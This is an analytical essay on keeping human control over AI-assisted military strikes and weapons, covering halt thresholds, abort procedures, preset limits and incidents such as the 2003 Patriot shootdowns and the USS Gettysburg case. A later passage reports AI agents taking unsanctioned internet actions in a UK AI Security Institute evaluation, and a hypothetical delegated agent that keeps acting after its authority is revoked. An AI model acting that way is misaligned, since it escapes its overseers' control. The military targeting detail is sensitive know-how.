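| Three calls | Five minutes of transcripts | One minute, with passages for and against marked | A passage the software failed to mark |
| Age of the entry for the building | No check | Five seconds | A change since that date |

The quick checks take a little under two minutes. If the officer spends another minute recording her own judgement before she sees the classification, she still has about nine minutes. She could use them to watch part of the video that the model did not flag, or to ask the drone crew what is in the yard now. Either would give her a chance to notice the water tankers or the clinic next door. If her headquarters filled the nine minutes with three more recommendations instead, she would see only what the software had selected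 for her.

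## Stopping the action before it takes effect

Suppose the officer approves the strike on the two-storey building at 14:05 and keeps the drone's video feed open. At 14:08 she sees a man filling jerrycans from a tap on one of the trucks. The aircrew already have her approval and will release the bomb at 14:12. To prevent that, she has to decide to stop the strike, give the order and get it to the aircraft in time. The crew must then obey, and she needs a way to confirm that they have.

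### How much doubt is enough

A man with a jerrycan doesn't prove that the building is harmless, because soldiers need water too. Whether the officer should stop the strike depends on how likely the recommendation is to be wrong and on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that it is wrong, H the harm of a wrongful strike and C the cost of losing a justified one. If she lets the strike go ahead, the expected loss is p × H. If she stops it, she loses something only if the recommendation was right, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × C. She should stop when going ahead has the larger expected loss:

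p × H > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + H)

If H is ten times C, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9.1%. A well-calibrated system that reports 90% confidence is wrong 10% of the time, so 90% confidence is not enough to proceed. The building's score of 0.91 only just passes, with a 9.0% chance of error. Almost any new reason for doubt, including the jerrycans, should be enough to stop the action.

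| Invented case | Harm of a wrongful strike, compared with the cost of losing a justified one | Stop if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Missile launcher about to fire, with a few civilians nearby | Equal | 50% |
| Suspected command post in a town | 10 times | 9% |
| The same building, when the aircraft can easily come back | 100 times | 1% |
| Missile approaching a ship over empty sea, with an interceptor ready | One-twentieth | 95% |

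The formula's result is only as accurate as the estimate of p. An officer who trusted the overconfident Air Force targeting model's score would have entered 10% for p when the real figure was 75%.

H and C are even harder to estimate, because H may stand for children's lives and C for soldiers' lives. One commander might set H at five times C and another at 50 times, which gives thresholds of 17% and 2%. Both would still stop at a 30% chance of error and go ahead at 1%. A commander can set the ratio for each type of target before the operation, so that an officer with four minutes left doesn't have to. The law also forbids some attacks, however large C is.

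The formula also covers only striking and stopping, but the officer can often pause and look again. If C is 1, H is 10 and the chance of error is 9%, striking and stopping have almost the same expected loss, about 0.9. If a second look always reveals the truth but a real target escapes during one look in ten, the expected loss falls to about 0.09. Even if the second look missed one error in five, the expected loss would be only about 0.27. A pause is therefore most useful when the officer is close to the threshold.

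Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays CNN's account of how American forces came close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East in the spring of 2026. An analyst at Special Operations Command had entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely and discovered the mistake. One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war".

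The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) gives much the same account, but both articles depend on CNN's four anonymous sources, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. If the account is right, a mistake could have done enormous harm. A cargo ship is slow and easy to follow, so officials could have spent another hour checking with little risk of losing it. They could have made the same check before any aircraft took off.

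### What a false halt costs

The harm done by wrongly halting an action depends largely on whether the force can try again. *Close Air Support* (2014), a US Joint Chiefs of Staff manual with a newer edition from 2019, covers air attacks on targets near friendly troops. It says aircraft can often reposition quickly to attack the same target again, but strong enemy defences may rule out a second pass. A controller can also order a "dry" pass, in which the crew fly the attack run without releasing a weapon.

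If the aircraft in the invented strike could hit the building on a second pass nine times out of ten, C would fall to a tenth of its value, apart from the fuel and a few minutes lost, and the threshold would fall from 9% to 1%. C would rise if the building had missiles on its roof, because a second pass would put the crew in danger again. In close air support, the troops who asked for the strike may also be under fire while they wait.

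Commanders notice mistaken halts more easily than justified ones. A launcher spared by a halt may fire the next day, and someone will ask who let it go, but nobody may ever learn that an officer was right to stop a strike that would have killed a family. A force can correct for this by keeping a drone over the target after a halt and recording what it finds. Without those records, it cannot tell whether an officer who halts strikes is judging the evidence well or is only being cautious.

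### When the operator doesn't respond

When an operator fails to respond, the effect of a veto window or an approval requirement depends partly on the reason for her silence.

| Operator's situation | Veto window | Approval requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Distracted by another task | The action goes ahead when the window closes | The action waits, and the target may leave |
| Overloaded | Every case she doesn't reach goes ahead | Cases she doesn't reach stay in the queue, unless she starts approving them unread |
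| Cut off | The action goes ahead, perhaps without her knowledge | The action doesn't happen, even if she would have approved it |

Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations in an hour, ten of them wrong, and the operator has time to review 60. Under a veto window, the other 40 go ahead, including about four wrongful strikes. Under an approval requirement, those 40 are blocked, and the force loses about 36 justified strikes. If each lost justified strike counts as 1 (C) and each wrongful strike as 10 (H), the total loss is 40 under the veto window and 36 under the approval requirement. If only five of the 100 recommendations were wrong, the loss would be 20 under the veto window and 38 under the approval requirement.

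The threshold for stopping a single strike therefore also applies to the choice of arrangement. Judged by expected losses alone, a veto window is better only if the error rate among unexamined cases is below C / (C + H). A force can't safely assume that this rate is average, because backlogs tend to build up in the busiest hours, when bad data, jamming or a sudden enemy move may also cause more mistakes.

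An approval requirement protects nobody if an overloaded operator clears her queue by approving everything. The strikes go ahead just as they would if she let a veto window expire, except that the log also records her consent to each one. In *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026) propose a mandatory approval gate in the Brazilian armed forces for any recommendation that would affect weapons. They have not built the system, but they suggest measuring how often people override its recommendations and how long they take to approve them. Approvals after one second would be a clear warning sign. A low override rate is harder to interpret, because it could mean either good recommendations or careless checking.

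American close air support uses both arrangements. Under Type 1 and Type 2 control, the aircrew may not release a weapon until the controller says "cleared hot" for that attack. Under Type 3, "cleared to engage" lets the aircrew start repeated attacks within limits the controller has set, for as long as the clearance lasts. If the controller turns to another problem, the next attack can go ahead without further approval. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff manual, the choice of control type depends on a risk assessment made before the attack.

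A force can soften either arrangement by passing unanswered cases to someone else. Wei and Shu propose automatically sending ambiguous or high-consequence cases to a higher level of review. In the invented strike, the software could alert a second officer at 14:06 if the first had not responded. This helps if the first officer is distracted or cut off, but does little if everyone is overloaded. Wei and Shu also want people to be able to reject an output without disrupting the rest of the work. An officer will hesitate to reject a recommendation if colleagues would then have to rebuild the day's strike plan.

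### Who may call a stop

In American close air support, only a controller with authority from the ground commander can clear an aircraft to release a weapon. Once the crew announce their attack run, everyone else stays off the radio until the controller clears or aborts the attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make one exception: "anyone can and should call an abort at any time they deem necessary". The controller must call an abort if friendly troops appear to be in danger, and is also supposed to watch for civilians entering the area.

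Giving more people the power to stop an attack than to start one makes sense when a wrongful strike does more harm than a missed one. It also makes mistaken halts more likely. If 20 people can stop a strike, and each independently objects by mistake to 1% of justified strikes, at least one of them will object to about 18% of those strikes. Short holds would limit the harm from these mistakes. For example, anyone could delay a strike for two minutes, but only the officer could cancel it.

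An enemy might also try to call off attacks by radio, so the crew and the controller can agree on an abort code. In the manual's example, the crew check in with the letters BRT, and the controller looks up the reply, D, in a document that the enemy doesn't have. He keeps the reply to himself unless he needs to stop the attack, and then says "abort delta" three times. If nobody has set a code, "abort, abort, abort" is enough. According to Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, any participant can make this uncoded call, and everyone involved must know whether a code is in use.

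Requiring an authentication code to abort a strike helps keep the enemy from forging aborts, but it may also block an infantryman who sees children run into the street and doesn't know the correct reply. A forged abort loses a justified strike, while a forged order to attack could kill the wrong people. When the second harm is much greater than the first, a force has good reason to demand stronger proof for an order to attack than for an order to stop. That changes if the enemy can forge aborts repeatedly, because the lost strikes add up.

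A valuable objection can come from someone with little authority. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, refused to report the alert as a confirmed strike, according to Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the false alarm. Arab News credits him with preventing a nuclear strike. Nobody can know what his superiors would have done, but Petrov thought that none of them would have questioned his report.

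Petrov could stop the alarm because it had to pass through him. The strike did not have to pass through the image analyst who recognised the water tankers, and her message arrived too late. When an analyst changes "military truck" to "water tanker", the software could follow the links in the evidence trail to every target that depends on the label. Within seconds, it could alert the officer and send the aircrew a hold. The officer would still decide whether to cancel the strike, but would learn of the objection in time to act on it.

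Removing people from the chain also removes chances to object. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, notes that soldiers and officers may exercise independent judgement in very narrow circumstances, such as when an order is illegal. If autonomous systems replace them, a single hack or bad order at the top could direct much of the force. Torges expects commanders to welcome better authentication because it protects their control, but he expects more resistance to refusals from below because those constrain the commander. In the invented strike, the aircrew can see the yard and may notice the jerrycans themselves. An autonomous aircraft would need someone else to notice them, or a rule requiring it to wait.

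### The latest moment to call

For an ordinary bomb, the last stop time is the moment of release minus the time the order takes to reach the crew and have an effect. If the order takes 15 seconds in the invented strike, the officer has to give it by 14:11:45. The aircraft may still look far from the target on a map when it is already too late to stop the bomb. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that crews attacking from medium altitude may release more than four nautical miles (over seven kilometres) from the target.

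| What someone wants to stop | Last stop time |
|---|---|
| Aircraft on its attack run | Weapon release, less the time to deliver the order |
| Bullet, ordinary shell or unguided bomb | Firing or release, less the same delay |
| Guided bomb that the crew can redirect | The first seconds of a fall that usually lasts less than 30 |
| Tomahawk cruise missile, Block IV or later | Some point during the flight |
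| Boarding of a ship | Before the team boards, although it can still withdraw afterwards |

Some guided bombs allow what the manual calls a post-launch abort, in which the crew move the point of impact after release, but the time to do this is extremely short. Suppose a bomb falls for 25 seconds and the crew can shift it usefully only in the first ten. If the controller's order and the crew's response take six seconds, the controller has four seconds to notice a passer-by and decide. In the manual, this is a last resort, and the manual warns against presenting it to decision-makers as a workable way to reduce civilian harm.

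A cruise missile can leave operators much more time. According to NAVAIR's *Tomahawk*, a page by the US Navy's aviation command, operators can redirect a Block IV missile in flight by satellite, either to any of 15 pre-programmed alternate targets or to new GPS coordinates. The missile can also circle while it waits for instructions. Raytheon (2015), the manufacturer, describes a test in which controllers in Bahrain gave a circling missile a new aim point on a Navy test range. The test showed that redirection works over long distances, but a circling missile gives controllers more time than one close to its target.

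In a hypothetical case, a cruise missile takes 20 minutes to reach its target and accepts no changes in the last two. An order to abort takes 30 seconds to reach the missile, so an officer must send it within 20 − 2 − 0.5 = 17.5 minutes of launch. If she waits until then, she gets only one attempt. If an acknowledgement takes another 30 seconds to return, she must send the first order by 16.5 minutes to leave time for a second.

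| Step | Latest time after launch |
|---|---|
| An analyst raises the doubt, if it takes three minutes to reach the officer and persuade her | 13.5 minutes |
| The officer sends the first order | 16.5 minutes |
| No acknowledgement has arrived, so she sends it again | 17.5 minutes |
| The missile stops accepting changes | 18 minutes |
| Impact | 20 minutes |

A missile's flight gives staff more time to check the evidence, but this helps only if someone keeps checking. A Tomahawk hit the school in Minab. If it was a Block IV or later version, controllers could in principle have redirected it after launch, but only if someone had discovered that the target was a school. Officers may also approve launches more readily because they expect to be able to change their minds. In the invented case, they could not reverse an approval after launch if the satellite link broke.

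### Confirming that the action has stopped

When the officer presses "cancel", her screen may show only that the software has sent the cancellation. She needs confirmation from further along the chain.

| Sign that the stop has worked | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|
| The screen shows "order sent" | The order never reached the aircraft |
| The aircraft's radio acknowledges it | The crew haven't heard or understood it |
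| The crew repeat it back | They may already have released the bomb |
| The crew report that they have broken off with the bomb still aboard | Another aircraft may have the same target |
| Radar and the drone show all the aircraft leaving | A copy of the order may be waiting in another queue |

Standard wording helps the crew understand an order over a bad radio. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve the word "cleared" for attacks in which the crew will actually release a weapon. If a controller said "you are not cleared" and static drowned out the "not", the crew would hear "you are cleared". The order "abort" avoids this risk because it doesn't depend on the word "not".

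Modern missiles can also confirm some orders themselves. The Block IV Tomahawk sends back messages about its condition and accuracy, according to *Navy Accepts Tactical Tomahawk to Fleet*, from the US military's media service, DVIDS. These messages would be stronger evidence than a record that the order was sent, but a faulty navigation system could make them wrong. A radar track from another source would provide an independent check.

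If no confirmation arrives, the officer can't tell whether the order got lost or only the reply did. She should be able to send the order again without doing harm. Repeating "go to this point" doesn't change where the missile goes, but repeating "move 300 metres east" could move it twice. A second link also helps. If each link fails 5% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail in only one of 400 attempts on average. But two radios that use the same satellite may fail together. Limits that the force sets in advance should determine what a weapon does by itself when every link is gone.

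Even when the link works, an order to stop may reach only some of the systems. If five drones each have a 95% chance of receiving the order, the chance that all five receive it is about 77%, assuming independent failures. The officer therefore needs a confirmation from each drone, because a single green light for the whole group could hide the fact that one is still attacking.

Copies are harder to find because the officer may not know they exist. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, gives a hypothetical example in which an operator withdraws a military logistics system's authority to redirect shipments. The main interface acknowledges the order, but a software agent to which the system has delegated part of the work keeps issuing changes through a separate service. The article recommends testing whether operators can revoke authority across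 all delegated processes, and using independent records to confirm the result.

In the invented strike, another headquarters might have copied the building onto its own list at 14:02. Cancelling the entry on the first list would not cancel the copy. Each copy should therefore carry the original's identifier, and the second headquarters should have to check that the original is still valid just before an attack. This check takes a few seconds and needs a working connection. If the connection fails, the force again has to choose whether getting no reply should mean "go ahead" or "wait".

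The Eurasia Review article also describes a real case from civilian testing, in which AI agents at the UK's AI Security Institute took unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs during a cyber evaluation. On 28 July 2026, after detecting unusual data transfers, the institute terminated the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. Isolation could contain anything that kept running after the order to terminate. The institute found no resulting harm outside the tests, but an hour would be far too long for most strikes.

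Much shorter losses of control can also do damage. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, mentions a US Navy test in which a drone escaped human control for three minutes and capsized a tugboat. The Coast Guard rescued the captain.

### Stops that do harm

Stopping a strike by steering a falling bomb away from its target can endanger people who were safe before, because the bomb still lands somewhere. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn in their manual that this may significantly increase the risk to civilians or friendly troops, and they urge particular caution in towns. The ground commander must therefore authorise a post-launch abort beforehand and set requirements for the new impact point and for the ground between it and the target. The manual states that "silence is not consent" to a diversion, so the crew must repeat the instructions back and receive explicit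 approval.

The same problem arises with a missile that has pre-programmed alternate targets. An alternate that was an empty training ground last week may have refugees on it today, and the officer may have spent 50 minutes checking the first target without checking the alternate. Someone should check the alternates before launch and again shortly before the last call, because there will be no time to check them during an emergency.

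The international standard IEC 60204-1 makes a distinction for factory machines that is also useful here. A category 0 stop cuts the machine's power at once. A category 1 stop is a controlled stop that keeps the power on until the machine has come to rest, then cuts it. Cutting the power immediately may be right for a saw that stops quickly by itself, but it could be dangerous for a machine that needs power to brake or to hold a heavy load.

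Cutting power to a drone over a town could drop it on someone. A controlled stop would instead make it cease its attack, climb and return to a safe landing place. Abruptly shutting down targeting software may also be wrong, because orders it has already sent could remain active while the officer loses the screen that shows them. A controlled stop would first block new orders, then cancel those already sent and wait for confirmation before shutting the software down. If the software is sending false orders faster than anyone can cancel them, cutting its connection at once may still do less harm.

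Under ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, resetting the stop button must not by itself restart the machine. A person has to start it separately. Targeting software needs the same rule, because a 20-minute halt can leave dozens of approved strikes waiting. If the software sent them all when the halt ended, crews would attack on evidence 20 minutes older than it was when the officer approved the strike. Each strike should instead go back to an officer as a new recommendation, so that the entry for the two-storey building would include the man with the jerrycans.

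## Setting limits in advance when nobody can stop the action in time

Any order to stop takes time, including an order for a controlled stop. In the 90-second case, the operator needed 65 seconds to check one source and get her order through. Some weapons have to act in less time than that. The times below are rough assumptions.

| Incoming threat | Time from detection to the last useful shot | What remains after a 65-second check |
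|---|---|---|
| Rocket-propelled grenade fired at a tank from 100 metres | 0.5 seconds | −64.5 seconds |
| Mortar shell heading for a base | 15 seconds | −50 seconds |
| Anti-ship missile first seen 25 kilometres away | 60 seconds | −5 seconds |

Even if the operator skips the evidence, noticing, deciding and acting take 25 seconds, which is still ten seconds too long for the mortar shell. An active protection system, which detects a rocket approaching a vehicle and shoots it down, therefore has to fire without waiting for human approval. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) exempts such systems from its five-second minimum.

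An operator may also be unable to stop a drone that has an hour of fuel left. If the drone's radio link fails, an order to stop won't reach it, however early the operator sends the order.

### What a person can still decide beforehand

A tank commander can't approve each shot by the tank's protection system, but he can switch the system off while his own infantry are walking beside the tank, where fragments could kill them. He decides this minutes or hours before any rocket arrives, so nobody has to react in time to prevent the harm. Other limits set in advance work the same way.

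| Limit | What it stops with nobody watching | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Fire at anything that doesn't match a description | The description is so broad that friends match it |
| Area | Fire outside a boundary | Civilians enter, or jamming makes the weapon misjudge its position |
| Duration | Fire after a set time | The facts change before the time runs out |
| Number of engagements | Further fire until a person resets the system | A larger attack gets through |
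| Switch to manual | Automatic fire once a set condition arises, such as friendly aircraft taking off | The system can't detect the condition, or nobody is at the screen |
| Behaviour without a link | An attack that no one can call off any longer | An enemy jams the link on purpose |

Suppose a lost civilian aircraft enters a defended zone once every ten hours on average. A system has about a 10% chance of meeting one if it is active for one hour, and about a 91% chance if it is active all day. An officer who switches the system on only when intelligence points to an attack removes most of the danger without improving the software.

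A limit on the number of engagements guards against a fault that repeats. If a fault makes 12 returning jets look like missiles, a system that stops after two engagements could fire at two of them at most, rather than all 12. But if the 12 contacts really are missiles, the same limit would leave ten of them unengaged, and they could sink the ship. A commander might therefore apply the limit only in the direction from which friendly aircraft are due to return.

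### When the link fails

A drone that always flies home when it loses contact is easy to defeat, because the enemy can protect every building within range of a jammer. If the drone always carries on, the officer cannot stop it once it is jammed. La Tercera's article on autonomous warfare, *Guerra autónoma*, quotes David Petraeus, a former director of the CIA, and Isaac Flanagan, who write that in Ukraine jamming and air defences have pushed both sides towards autonomy, and that no commander there can count on continuous human control.

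One compromise is to let an approval expire. Suppose a drone replaces the aircraft in the invented strike on the two-storey building. It is due to attack at 14:12 but loses its link at 14:08. If its approval remains valid for three minutes without contact, the drone breaks off at 14:11, but if the approval remains valid for five, it attacks. The longer period might be acceptable for an isolated radar station that a person has identified and can't move, but it is hard to justify for a yard that anyone can walk into. Where the drone goes after breaking off also needs checking, just as a missile's alternate targets do.

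### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

In August 2026 The New York Times reported on a Russian drone that apparently had no link to an operator. On 6 July it was flying towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia when it struck a wall and exploded. It killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48, according to Proto Thema's *Πόλεμος στην Ουκρανία*.

Ukrainian officials and drone experts told the newspaper that people had programmed the drone to fly to that station. Once it was close, its software chose the exact target by itself, most likely the propane tanks. Investigators found a small Nvidia computer in the wreckage and no antenna. About five other drones flew with it, and none gave off radio signals. The Russians had not encrypted the computer's contents, and ČT24's *Ruský dron řízený AI zabil tři civilisty* adds that investigators could see which objects the software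 had learned to recognise, including fuel tanks and petrol stations.

This is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone at the end, but weaker evidence of what the software had selected in its last seconds, which the experts describe only as probable. The foreign accounts all trace back to one newspaper article, whose evidence comes largely from one side in the war. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) says only that the investigators believe they can prove their claim. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the think tank CSIS, was also careful, telling the newspaper that this "would be" the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system causing civilian casualties.

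Headlines such as *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) give the drone more independence than the reporting supports, because people chose the petrol station. ČT24 reports that the drone missed the fuel tanks and hit a nearby structure. A direct hit could well have killed more people. If the Ukrainian account is right, the drone had limits on area and target type, but both led it to a place where civilians buy fuel. It had no radio on board, so the last chance to stop it was at launch.

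The International Committee of the Red Cross strongly opposes AI weapons that work without human involvement, according to El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026). Some experts consider them safer because software can search a camera image more precisely than a pilot can. The drone attack described in the article is weak evidence for either view, since a human pilot might have hit the same wall.

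### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented failure of limits set in advance is the loss of a British Tornado on 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war. The jet was returning to its base in Kuwait when an American Patriot missile destroyed it and killed both crew members. The British inquiry's findings appear in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

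Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Its computer identified such missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of a reply to an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal. The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The Tornado began to match them when it started descending towards the airfield.

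The Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF signal and got no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and that the cockpit didn't show the fault. A second IFF code, which all coalition aircraft used, might have identified the jet, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and had limited information about the surrounding airspace.

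The crew had about one minute to decide, much longer than the "less than ten seconds" that ARI gives for the same case but still five seconds short of the 65-second check. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports a compatible conclusion from US Central Command, whose investigators found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within existing procedures.

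The crew followed rules that allowed them to shoot down a friendly jet. A hypothetical example suggests why the lack of an IFF reply was such a poor sign of an enemy. Suppose 1,000 friendly aircraft pass a battery for every hostile missile, and 1% of them have faulty IFF. The crew will see ten friendly aircraft that don't reply for each missile that doesn't. If one in 20 of those aircraft also flies like a missile, a third of the contacts that meet both conditions are still friendly. Tighter criteria based on the missiles Iraq actually had would have reduced that share, and the inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter.

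Eleven days later, on 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had mistaken a jet for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) recounts that the battery's launchers were on standby when the false missile track appeared, and the crew received an order to make them ready. The system was in auto-fire mode and only standby had kept it from firing, so it launched once the launchers were ready.

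After the Tornado inquiry, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a controlling authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn of every kind of IFF failure. In a 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called for more operator involvement and control, and for matching changes to software, displays and training. It noted that coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties in airspace with some 60 Patriot units, so the batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. At one million observations, an error rate of one in 500,000 would produce two shootdowns.

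### USS Gettysburg

More than 20 years later, the crew of the American cruiser USS Gettysburg made a similar mistake. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, after an attack by Houthi forces from Yemen, they were directing air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. They mistook two F/A-18s returning to the carrier for anti-ship missiles and fired an SM-2 missile at each. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit, and rescuers picked them up. The second missile missed.

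Much of the equipment that should have identified the jets had failed. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes regular outages of Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft share, and repeated faults in the ship's IFF. The system had tagged both jets as "unknown", and people on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had landed. The Washington Times (2025) adds that a new shift had just taken over in the ship's combat information centre and did not know about the IFF fault.

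But the Navy's investigators found that people across the carrier group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", as quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*.

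The two launches were about a minute apart, and the second jet's crew saw the first jet explode before the cruiser fired at them. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. Yet the battle watch captain, who could have ordered a cease-fire, did not do so for almost five minutes. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* mentions cease-fire calls that the cruiser's crew ignored or didn't hear, so others seem to have tried to stop the firing. The investigators thought that the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the second shot.

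A preset limit could have done this for him. For instance, the ship's system might have refused a second launch near the carrier until someone had asked the carrier which aircraft were still in the air. The delay would have endangered the ship if the contact had been a missile, since one flying at 300 metres a second covers three kilometres during a ten-second call. An exception for contacts too close to allow time for a call would reduce that risk but would also weaken the protection for jets about to land.

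It is unclear whether the cruiser's crew aborted the second missile, or could have. *Stress of Houthi Combat Was a Key Factor* (2025) reports that the ship stopped it shortly before impact, and The Washington Times reports that it deactivated. The jet's crew told investigators that they used their afterburners, saw the missile's motor burn out and felt it pass one or two plane-lengths behind them. These accounts could all be true, because a missile that has lost its guidance keeps flying. Days after the incident, Fox News reported that the Navy was looking into whether the cruiser had switched off the guidance. The public summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) mentions a near miss but no abort, and the Navy heavily redacted the full report.

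Some naval interceptors can destroy themselves on command. In a June 2017 test, a sailor mistakenly marked the target as friendly, and the SM-3 interceptor self-destructed, according to CSIS's *Sailor Error Responsible for Failed Intercept Test*. The SM-3 is a different missile from the SM-2, so the test doesn't show what Gettysburg's crew could do. Mistakenly stopping the interceptor could also have led to many deaths if the target had been a real ballistic missile.

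The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis combat system and started 15 training initiatives. A senior officer told reporters that the IFF problem had affected other ships too. A limit that depends on IFF could therefore have failed on several ships at once.

### The five-second trading halt of 2010

Financial markets offer some evidence that an automatic pause can work even when it is too short for anyone to investigate. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed the crash in a joint report that September.

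A large trader had started an automated programme to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Other computers bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other, and the price fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m. the exchange's software detected that further orders could push the price down too far and automatically paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, selling had eased, buyers had returned, and the price soon began to recover.

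The halt came just before the recovery and plausibly caused it, but this has not been proven. The halt also applied only to the futures. Many individual shares kept falling afterward, and some traded for a cent.

An exchange can halt every trader at once, but a ship that holds its fire does not halt the missile coming towards it. The exchanges also cancelled thousands of the worst trades afterwards, and nobody can undo a shootdown. The trading halt is a better model for software that only one side runs. If a targeting program that normally proposes 40 targets an hour proposes 400, an automatic pause would give staff a chance to look for a fault before anyone acts on the list.

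### Moving the judgement earlier

If people set the limits with care, the weapon's later actions may still count as theirs. Burak Oktenli makes a version of this argument in RUSI's *The Hour That Worked*, a guest commentary on Operation Midnight Hammer, the American attack on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Seven B-2 bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on two of the sites within about 25 minutes. Planners, rather than the pilots, had already chosen the targets, the weapon and the number of bombs, in part over years of designing and testing the bomb. Oktenli argues that people judge better with full information and no time pressure than in the seconds before an attack.

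He contrasts this with the much larger campaign against Iran in 2026, in which, he argues, compressing the targeting process removed the moment when someone would have checked the data on the school in Minab. He accepts that a few nuclear sites under long observation are easier targets, and that nobody can script most battles. He demands only that, at any tempo, there be a point others can inspect where a person used real authority and someone validated the data. Setting limits in advance would also benefit allies. A national representative who has the power to refuse to take part in a strike can study the limits before an operation, but has no chance to object during an exchange that lasts seconds.

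The Minab case fits this argument less well than Oktenli suggests. If the school had been on target lists for years, as a former defence official believed, somebody made the judgement early, without time pressure, and it went out of date. Midnight Hammer is also an imperfect model for autonomous weapons, because the bombers' crews could have turned back and the targets were buried facilities that couldn't move.

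Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that the usual demand for "meaningful human control" is too narrow because it assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage every detail. Their model is mission command, a practice in many Western armies in which a commander states the purpose, the acceptable risk and the constraints, and subordinates decide how to carry out the task. A person might command an autonomous system in the same way, without approving each of its actions.

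Mission command relies on subordinates who understand the purpose of their orders. Suppose a commander tells a platoon to stop all vehicles at a bridge so that enemy troops can't cross. A soldier who sees an ambulance full of children knows that firing on it would not serve that purpose. A machine with the limit "vehicles, at this bridge, until noon" would not make an exception for the ambulance unless somebody had put ambulances into its settings. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty by answering "yes and no" to whether machines can meet several principles of mission command. They also list monitoring the situation among a commander's functions, but monitoring is of little use when the commander's orders can't arrive in time.

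### A civilian aircraft in a defended zone

In a hypothetical case, an air base shares its runway with a civilian airport. At 06:00, with the airspace closed, an officer sets the base's air-defence system to fire by itself for 12 hours. It may attack anything that comes within 20 kilometres, flies towards the base and doesn't answer an identification signal. At 11:00 the authorities reopen the airspace for evacuation flights, but nobody tells the air-defence crew. At 11:40 an airliner whose transponder has failed descends towards the runway, and the system shoots it down.

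The officer's decision was reasonable at 06:00. It also meets much of Oktenli's demand, because investigators can see who made the decision and what information supported it, which helps them assign responsibility. But it does not help the passengers. Mission command would have helped a human crew who knew that evacuation flights were coming, but the machine had only its three conditions, and the airliner met all of them.

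Better limits could have spared the airliner. Suppose the interceptor needs 20 seconds to reach its target, so checking one source and then intercepting takes 85 seconds. A cruise missile flying at 240 metres a second covers the 20 kilometres in 83 seconds, which is too little time for a person to check even one source. The airliner, at 130 metres a second, takes about 154 seconds, which is enough for an operator to check two sources and still fire if she has to. The officer could allow automatic fire only at contacts that will arrive in less than 85 seconds and send all slower ones to a person. That would include attack drones flying at 50 metres a second, which would give her more than six minutes.

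This rule would not protect a fast military jet with the same fault as the Tornado. To protect one, the officer has to deal with the change at 11:00. If the settings expire every 12 hours and changes come at random moments, the system works on outdated assumptions for an average of six hours after each change. With hourly renewal, the average falls to 30 minutes. At one evacuation flight an hour, about six flights are exposed to the old settings after each change under 12-hour expiry, compared with about one flight for every two changes under hourly renewal.

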